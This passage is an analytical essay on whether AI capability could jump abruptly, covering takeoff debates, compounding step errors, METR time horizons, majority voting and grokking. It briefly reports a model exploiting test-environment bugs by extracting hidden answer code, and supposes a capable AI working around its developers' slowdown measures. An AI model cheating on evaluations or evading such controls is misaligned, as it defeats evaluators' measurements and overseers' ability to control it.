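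His arithmetic is right about the long run, as the table above shows. But the formula for piles below the threshold supports Christiano. Suppose each improvement that people make to AI enables the AI to add *k* more, each of those leads to *k* further ones, and so on. The total is then 1/(1 − *k*) times what people achieve alone. A self-improver with *k* = 0.999 would multiply human progress a thousandfold, which is far from mediocre. Christiano's milestone, the point at which AI makes the combined effort of people and machines twice as productive, corresponds to *k* = 0.5. In this simple model, research would speed up twofold and then tenfold before the loop could sustain itself.

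Whether those speed-ups would give useful warning depends on how quickly *k* rises. If *k* takes five years to go from 0.5 to 1, people will have plenty of time to notice. If it takes a month, Yudkowsky's "month before" is about right, and the warning may be even weaker, because each speed-up needs many generations to show its full effect.

Christiano expects the slower course because he thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, so the loop should start at the pace of human research. He asks why AI would take the lead only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling still took a year. He expects the pace to quicken after that. If AI has made research twice as fast, the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after it three. But he thinks an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI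 to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. That would be like building the pile far past layer 57 with the cadmium in place and then pulling all of it out at once.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can measure the speed of AI research well enough to say when machines match people at it, and he asked what the vertical axis on a graph of that speed would be. Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task is falling, or how fast the quality of results is rising at constant spending. Yudkowsky said the first would be good to know but doubted that it bears on anything important. A forecast like Fermi's would require a measure that both of them accept and a way to separate what AI contributes from what people do.

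### Where the comparison breaks down

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argues that the leap in explosive power from nuclear weapons is not good evidence about thresholds, because the leap and the crossing of a threshold were separate events. In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Chemical explosives also work by chain reaction, so the chain reaction alone doesn't explain the leap. The leap came from switching to a far denser source of energy, with no intermediate source available.

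Critical mass cannot be the main reason nobody built feeble nuclear bombs first, a possibility Grace considers. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even if the power of bombs had risen steadily over that whole period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Christiano asked in an essay for historical examples of a missing ingredient that made a technology suddenly take off, and Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons. On Grace's account, they are a good example of finding a new source of power, but not of crossing a critical point.

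Another objection is that in a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor *k* is separate from the quantity being multiplied. The arrangement of fuel sets *k*, and the neutrons multiply without changing it. Adding neutrons to a subcritical pile makes the count jump, but it always falls back. In the simplest models of self-improvement, capability drives its own growth, so *k* changes as the process runs. Fire may be a closer comparison, because burning produces the heat that sustains it, and a big enough flame can light wood that a small one can't.

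A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *k* equals an AI's ability on some scale and starts at 0.9, and each improvement is permanent and *k* times the size of the one before. If the first improvement is 0.004, the later ones shrink towards zero and *k* levels off near 0.96. If the first is 0.006, *k* passes 1 after nearly fifty rounds, reaches 2 at about round 110, and passes 40 within a few more rounds. The loop looks harmless for most of that time, and its past growth would be a bad guide to the last few rounds.

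*k* can also drift downward. Designers generally build reactors so that heat lowers *k*, which makes a surge in power slow itself down. If useful ideas become harder to find as AI improves, that would have the same effect on research. We can't tell from the pile which kind of drift to expect, because its *k* stayed constant unless someone moved a control rod.

The control rod is a weak point in the comparison. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks do not try to push the rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. A capable AI with a reason to keep improving might try to get around whatever its developers used to slow it down.

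## Falling error rates and the length of tasks that succeed

An AI system might become useful quite suddenly, without any feedback loop, by making fewer mistakes. If a task has many steps and a single wrong step ruins the result, a small drop in the error rate can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The outcome depends on step accuracy, the chance that a system carries out one step correctly, which researchers can measure in advance.

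### How step errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent of each other, and it never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

A 1,000-step task succeeds 0.004% of the time when each step is 99% accurate, 37% of the time at 99.9%, and 90% of the time at 99.99%.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from this arithmetic in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", prepared for a 2023 debate at New York University. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are autoregressive, meaning they write one small piece of text at a time, each based on the pieces before it. If every piece carries the same risk of error, the chance that an answer is still correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

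Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and reach a hopeful conclusion. They solve the formula for the task length at which a system succeeds with probability *s*:

$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The number of steps a system can complete with a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each improvement in accuracy makes the achievable task ten times longer, but the score on a test of single steps rises by 0.9 percentage points and then by only 0.09, so progress on that test seems to be slowing.

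LeCun's conclusion holds if the error rate stays constant, because some tasks will then always be too long for the system to complete. So far, the error rate has fallen. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes on METR's software tasks, and the best models now have a time horizon of about a working week, roughly 600 times as long.

Each halving of the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete half the time, whatever the starting rate. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% raises that length from 3 steps to between 6 and 7, and cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% raises it from 346 to 693. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth in task length as sharp once step accuracy passes about 80%. It looks sharp when length is plotted against accuracy, but nothing special happens at 80%, and a threshold appears only when someone needs a task of a particular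 length done.

### How wide the transition is

For a task of fixed length, success reaches 10% when −*n* ln *p* has fallen to 2.30, and 90% when it has fallen to 0.105. The number of steps cancels out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} \approx 22$$

The per-step error rate has to fall about 22-fold to raise success from 10% to 90%, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. For a task of only ten steps, the figure is closer to 20-fold. This is a fairly gradual transition, about as wide as a Hill function's with an exponent of 1.4.

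Success on long tasks can still seem to jump suddenly, because the longer the task, the narrower the range of step accuracy over which the transition happens. That range is 79% to 99% for a ten-step task, 99.77% to 99.99% for a 1,000-step task, and about 0.0002 of a percentage point wide for a million-step task. But if error rates fall by a constant proportion each year, every transition takes the same time, and it just comes later for longer tasks. The system becomes able to do longer and longer tasks one after another rather than all at once.

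### Running sums

Sinha and colleagues also tested how closely real models fit the formula. They designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that a model could fail only through errors in execution. They gave the model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

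The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones could already do a single step.

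To find out why accuracy falls over long tasks, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the invented answers were all correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a record full of mistakes is likeliest to continue with another mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters mostly overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of past errors.

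Self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because they count a run as failed from its first mistake. It does make errors harder to repair in work that can survive an early mistake. Self-conditioning can be prevented, since Qwen3 thinking models, which reason in writing before each answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

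Thinking also produced the biggest leap in the study. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up in one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. When the models had to answer directly, none of those tested got past six, and DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, step accuracy was about 99.81% for Gemini and about 99.99% for GPT-5, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points produced an 18-fold difference in length.

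Going from under 4 steps to over 100 is at least 4.6 doublings. METR's time horizons were then doubling about every seven months on the long-run trend, so the jump would equal nearly three years of progress at that pace, though the tasks are so different that this is only a rough comparison. The jump also came from a new method, and nobody had observed DeepSeek's step accuracy rising gradually to a critical value. It is therefore better evidence that new methods can cause jumps than that compounding can.

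### From doublings to months

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a long task has to be one coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split among helpers, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes new problems. METR would therefore not count adding 2,000 numbers as a long task. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their one-turn sums could in theory be done in parallel.

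METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results to estimate its time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

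If horizons grow because error rates fall, a 22-fold fall in the error rate lengthens the horizon 22-fold, or about 4.5 doublings. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and Faisal's more recent figure is 3.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would go from completing a certain kind of task one time in ten to nine times in ten in about 16 months. At seven months per doubling, this would take 31 months.

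Sixteen months is short for a legislature or a university course, but long enough for several generations of models to come out, each of which would do visibly better than the last. On this simple account, compounding produces a real threshold for each length of task, and models cross it quickly but with many partial successes along the way.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord checked this assumption against METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using the hazard rate from survival analysis. This is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far. Each stretch is measured in the minutes a person would need to complete it.

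If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error of the predicted value.

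People fit the pattern less well. They had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them 6% on tasks of twelve hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the group mixed people of different ability.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

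$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale, and the shape κ determines how the risk changes during the task. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard rate, and a κ below 1 means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and a κ of about 0.37 for people.

That persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant rate as a default assumption in February. All the models deviated from it in the same direction, and by a statistically significant amount. The better fit alone would have been weak evidence because, as Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

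The difference is large for long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard rate succeeds 0.1% of the time. An agent with a κ of 0.6 succeeds 6% of the time, and one with the human value of 0.37 succeeds 20% of the time.

Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard rate even if the risk of failure were constant within each task. A falling rate therefore need not mean that agents become more reliable as they work. METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third.

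Whatever the cause, a lower κ makes the transition wider. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.45/κ doublings. The table also includes a logistic curve like METR's, whose steepness is calculated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons.

| How success falls with task length | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (κ = 1) | 4.5 | 16 months | 31 months |
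| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 4.9 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Logistic curve | 6.3 | 23 months | 44 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 7.4 | 27 months | 52 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | 12.0 | 43 months | 84 months |

Progress so far has come almost entirely from changes in λ. According to Ord, κ has barely moved as models improved, so the transition shows no sign of narrowing. If agents came to fail the way people do, the transition would widen considerably.

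### The horizon at 99% reliability

Much useful work needs a success rate well above 50%, especially where failures are costly or hard to notice. At higher success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon is 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate, but about 2 minutes with a κ of 0.6.

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does, and Ord reports that the logistic gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them, and measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

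The time lag is less uncertain than the horizon itself because each doubling is quick. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does if the hazard rate is constant, and about 37 months after if κ is 0.6. Dependable automation of week-long tasks might therefore come two or three years after the 50% horizon reaches a week.

That assumes horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, as the 50% and 80% horizons did in METR's original data. Early in 2026, commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% horizon had risen sharply for Claude Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon stayed close to its earlier straight-line trend. The gap may be noise. If it is real, reliability is falling further behind, and the crossing will take longer than the table's estimate.

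### How good the measurements are

METR's tests are becoming too easy to measure the latest models reliably. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it said the latest models could already do most of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the latest pace. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

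One problem is that few of the tasks are long. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models when it was published, so one or two extra successes could significantly lengthen a model's measured horizon. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. The same report suggests that models' judgement is improving gradually. METR's staff rated evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

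Cheating is a newer difficulty in measuring time horizons. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated.

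The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. Such errors should therefore have little effect on the conversion into months, which depends only on the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time as well, but this possibility is untested.

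A more serious doubt is whether any of this applies to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of early September. By Naam's ratios, the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

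If OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work is two to three hours and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, success falls very gradually as tasks get longer. The matching κ is between 0.4 and 0.5, which would stretch the transition to around ten doublings, or three years even at METR's fast pace. But Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% to reach 50%. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the shortfall at 80%, and that part of it would not show that agents are unreliable on the tasks they could do.

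### Infinite horizons

A time horizon, the task length calculated from step accuracy, grows without limit as that accuracy approaches 100%, even if the system's ability stays limited. For example, a pocket calculator that never makes an error has an infinite time horizon on running sums.

An error rate that falls steadily to zero is enough to produce a sudden jump in the length of tasks an AI can complete. Suppose an AI's error rate starts at 1% per step and falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month. Its 50% horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error, is 69 at the start, 138 after five months, 693 after nine, and infinite after ten. The horizon grows roughly hyperbolically even though the error rate falls by the same amount every month.

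Using a 50% pass mark can create an even stranger jump. If a system misunderstands 51% of its assignments at the outset and carries out the rest flawlessly, however long they are, its success rate is 49% at every length, so it has no 50% horizon. If it learns to understand two more assignments in every hundred, its 50% horizon becomes infinite, though it still has no 80% horizon.

METR's unit, the time a person needs, can cause a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If difficulty levelled off again somewhere above a week, for instance because a three-month project needs few skills that a one-month project doesn't, a small improvement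 could extend the horizon across that whole range. And because METR's times mostly come from people who succeeded, even an infinite horizon would show only that a system can handle work that people can finish, and would be little evidence of whether it can solve problems that nobody can.

The data do not yet suggest that the time horizon will become infinite at a finite date. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The later speed-up, from a doubling every seven months to one every three and a half, could have been the start of a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In that case, if the next doubling from the beginning of 2026 had taken 3.5 months, the horizon would have become infinite by the end of the summer. In late 2026 it was still finite and doubling at about the same pace as before.

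## When errors are corrected faster than they are made

Error correction can create a true critical level. A system that repairs mistakes more slowly than they spread will fail if the task is long enough, but once it repairs them faster than they spread, it can get through a task of almost any length. Without correction, errors compound, and each halving of the error rate just doubles the length of task the system can finish, so there is no critical error rate.

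### Majority voting

Suppose three independent copies of a system answer a yes-or-no question and the majority wins. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, the majority is wrong with probability

$$e' = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

Taking the majority vote of three independent copies reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. A second round of voting, among three such groups, reduces it to about one in 3.8 million. Voting reduces errors only when each copy's error rate is below the critical value of 50%. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and more rounds make it worse.

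This assumes that nothing goes wrong in counting the votes. If the counter itself gives the wrong output with probability ε, one round of voting leaves an error rate of

$$e' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

After many rounds, the error rate settles at

$$e^* = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \sqrt{3 - \frac{2}{1-2\varepsilon}}\,\right]$$

The error rate is 1.03% if the counter fails 1% of the time, 15% if it fails 10% of the time, and 38% if it fails 16% of the time. The expression under the root reaches zero when the counter's failure rate, ε, is 1/6. Beyond that point, repeated voting drives the error rate to 50%, however reliable the original copies were. The transition is continuous because the error rate rises steeply towards this threshold but doesn't jump.

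In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine made of faulty parts could compute reliably. Sun (2025) explains the worry in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, which was that errors would build up along a chain of operations until the output had little to do with the input. Von Neumann's solution was to run many copies of the computation in parallel and repeatedly restore the majority value. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) summarises the result that a noisy circuit can imitate a perfect one with a modest number of extra components if each component's error rate is below a threshold.

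No design can tolerate unlimited noise. Sun derives a bound from work by William Evans and Leonard Schulman for circuits whose components have three inputs each. The bound rules out reliable computation on many inputs once each component fails about 21% of the time. It also implies that a large circuit needs at least 1.7 times as many layers as a perfect one if its components fail 10% of the time, and at least 14 times as many if they fail 20% of the time.

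Quantum computers have a similar threshold. Their basic units, qubits, are so fragile that engineers spread the information of one qubit over many. A code that can repair any single error fails only when two occur together, so it turns an error rate *p* into roughly *Cp*², where *C* counts the harmful pairs. This is an improvement only if *p* is below 1/*C*. With *m* layers of such codes, the error rate becomes

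$$p_m = \frac{(Cp)^{2^m}}{C}$$

If *C* is 100, the threshold is 1%. Starting from 0.1%, three layers reduce the error rate to one in ten billion, but starting from 2%, two layers raise it to 16%. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, among others, proved in the 1990s that a quantum computation can be any length if the error rate is below some threshold. In practice, crossing the threshold brought no sudden jump. On Google's Willow chip in 2024, each increase in code size only about halved the error rate, and a useful machine needs many such increases.

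### A model of repair

In ordinary work, people and AI agents often go back and fix mistakes later, and an unfixed mistake can cause others. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, captures both effects. Let *n* be the number of open errors in a project. New errors appear at a steady rate *a*, each open error causes further ones at rate *b*, and each gets repaired at rate *r*:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = a + (b - r)\,n$$

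The number of open errors levels off at *a*/(*r* − *b*) if *r* exceeds *b*, and grows exponentially if *b* exceeds *r*. The ratio *b*/*r* corresponds to the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. The table uses *a* = 1 new error per day and *b* = 0.5 per day.

| Repair rate per day | Open errors after 5 days | After 30 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 191 | 220,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
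| 0.6 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

Projects with repair rates of 0.4 and 0.6 look fairly similar after five days, but after a hundred days the one with the higher rate is in good order and the other is hopeless. A test made of short tasks could therefore miss the threshold.

Suppose the project fails once 20 errors are open. It then lasts 11 days at a repair rate of 0.4, 20 days at 0.5 and 40 days at 0.54, but at 0.55 the average number of open errors never reaches 20. Random variation would make this boundary less sharp, because the number can still reach 20 by chance when repair is faster. At a repair rate of 1, however, this would take about 60 years on average.

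### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied voting to a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that write out the whole solution in one go usually fail beyond five or six disks.

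Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

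If a wrong answer has probability *e* and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the chance that it gets *k* votes ahead first is

$$\frac{e^k}{e^k + (1-e)^k}$$

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the chance of finishing the puzzle is effectively zero without voting, 35% with a lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The next table gives the lead needed for a 95% chance.

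| Error rate per step | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 49% | 421 | 21,000 |
| 50% or more | no lead is enough | – |

The critical error rate is 50%, but a system just below it would be far too expensive to use. The cost declines steadily as the error rate falls further, so long tasks become affordable first for users with large budgets and later for those with smaller ones.

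If the budget is fixed, however, voting makes the transition sharper. Without voting, the error rate has to fall 22-fold to raise success on a long task from 10% to 90%. With a required lead of *k* votes, it has to fall by a factor of the *k*th root of 22, which is 2.8 for a lead of three. If error rates halve every 3.6 months, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about five months with a three-vote lead, instead of 16 without voting.

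As with written reasoning on the running sums, the jump here came from a new method. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on these moves was already far below 50% before researchers added voting. This kind of capability can build up unused and then appear as soon as somebody finds the right method.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one correct answer, and the system could compare answers by checking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to handle steps that require insight, where good answers may differ.

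### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that both runs got wrong. But in the full experiment, one move needed 18 votes because the model kept repeating the same errors.

Voting failed on a different puzzle because the model kept repeating the same errors. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves were easy, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. It tended to lose count in a long row of identical pieces. With voting on each move, its success rate fell from 76% at *n* = 11 to 16% at *n* = 12, although the number of moves rose only from 143 to 168. At *n* = 12, the error rate on some moves had passed 50%, and on those moves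 extra votes only confirm the wrong answer.

Pushkin and Abbé got past some of these hard steps by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and by combining plans that started from different positions. The success rate at *n* = 12 rose to 56%, but this method cost more than four times as much as voting alone. The hard steps also differed between models, so mixing models might help.

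Mixing models has limits too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges assess 1,000 items and found that together they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that, on open-ended mathematics and code, there are some questions that all 67 models it covers get wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right.

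Checking an answer repeatedly runs into the same problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a system whose answers are right half the time, with checks that each catch 70% of errors. If the checks were independent, answers that passed ten of them would be right 99.9994% of the time. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 98.2%, because errors that pass the early checks are likely to pass the later ones too. A chain of such steps would have a 50% horizon of about 117,000 steps with independent checks, but only 38 with correlated ones. These numbers come from theory and simulated data, but developers can measure the correlation.

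Errors that no check detects still compound. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that retrying rejected steps does not lower the error rate among accepted steps. If accepted errors are irreversible, a 90% chance of success requires that rate to be at most 0.11% for 100 steps and 0.011% for 1,000. This threshold keeps falling as tasks get longer. But a system can make errors very often and still succeed if its checks are good enough.

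Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running sums, taking the majority answer from several attempts by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at each turn. Together, the attempts used as much text as the model would have needed to reason in writing. Voting helped only slightly, and less than written reasoning or a larger model did. One possible reason is that each attempt started from the same history, including any earlier mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each model call only the information it needed for the next move.

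### How well models repair their own work

Evidence on real agents suggests that *b*, the rate at which errors cause more errors, is well above zero. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed runs on three agent tests and judged that past mistakes had contributed to later ones in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failures. Their finding that reasoning models are immune to this effect may not generalize. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that reasoning models also do worse after earlier errors, although models in general were less affected on its coding task.

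Repair rates depend heavily on where the feedback comes from. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models, in which 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after its self-checks, even though the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models correcting themselves based on their own checks changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Requiring a majority or even all of nine checks to find fault before making a change did not solve the problem. Running a repair process like this more often increases the number of errors.

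Outside feedback can help models correct their errors. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use software tools under constraints, models received detailed descriptions of their errors. OpenAI's o3 fixed 19% of its errors and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65%. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated problems into logic programs, which a computer can run, and revising the programs raised average performance from 55% to 78%.

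None of these studies measured *b* and *r* on the same work, so they can't show which side of the critical level today's agents are on. It's also possible that *r* may not rise as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. If so, models could become more accurate without much change in the balance between how fast errors spread and how fast they are corrected.

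### One critical rate or many

Real work probably has many critical error rates, because its steps differ in how errors spread and how easy those errors are to detect. Even von Neumann's circuits have more than one. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas* distinguishes the noise level at which a circuit can clean up its signals from the level at which it can also compute with them.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes an agent that works out the value-added tax due on a sale. The agent must classify the product, then determine the jurisdiction, the rate, any exemptions and who has to pay. A wrong classification can bias all four later decisions. Voting would help if the agent misclassifies products at random, but not if it consistently misreads the same rule.

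Slow feedback also limits error correction. A compiler can expose a coding error in seconds, so an agent may fix it before it causes others. But a poor choice of research question may go unnoticed for months, and until then *r* is close to zero for that error, however capable the agent is.

Different kinds of step will therefore tend to cross their thresholds at different times, and a job that needs all of them will keep failing until the last one crosses. Suppose a job has ten kinds of step, and an agent handles nine of them 99.9% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time. It will complete about 10% of jobs. If better checks raise the tenth to 90%, it will complete about 89%. That could happen within months if a new source of feedback becomes available, and nobody could predict it from the agent's scores on the other nine.

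## Abrupt learning inside neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Most measures of this process change smoothly, but sometimes a skill goes from absent to nearly perfect within a small part of the training run. Researchers often call this a phase transition. Whether such a transition is evidence about jumps in overall ability depends partly on whether longer training, a larger network or more data triggers it.

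### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do division in a number system that wraps around after 96. They trained it on half of all possible problems and tested it on the rest. It solved nearly all the training problems within 1,000 steps. It solved almost none of the new problems until about step 100,000, and took close to 1,000,000 steps to solve nearly all of them. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

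The improvement took up most of the run, though it looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis. Power and colleagues had also chosen settings to show how late generalisation can begin. The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, with 25–30% of the problems in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data made generalisation take 40–50% longer. Removing five points would make it take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, performance on new problems roughly kept pace with performance on the training set.

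*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during the delay. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 112, using 30% of the possible pairs. They then analyzed the trained network and found that it turned numbers into angles and added them with trigonometric identities, using five main frequencies.

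Researchers tracked the growth of the network's trigonometric method in two ways. The "restricted loss" is the network's error when they delete every frequency from its output except the five that the method uses. The "excluded loss" is its error on the training problems when they delete only those five. Deleting them has little effect on a network that has memorised its answers, but makes one that uses trigonometry fail.

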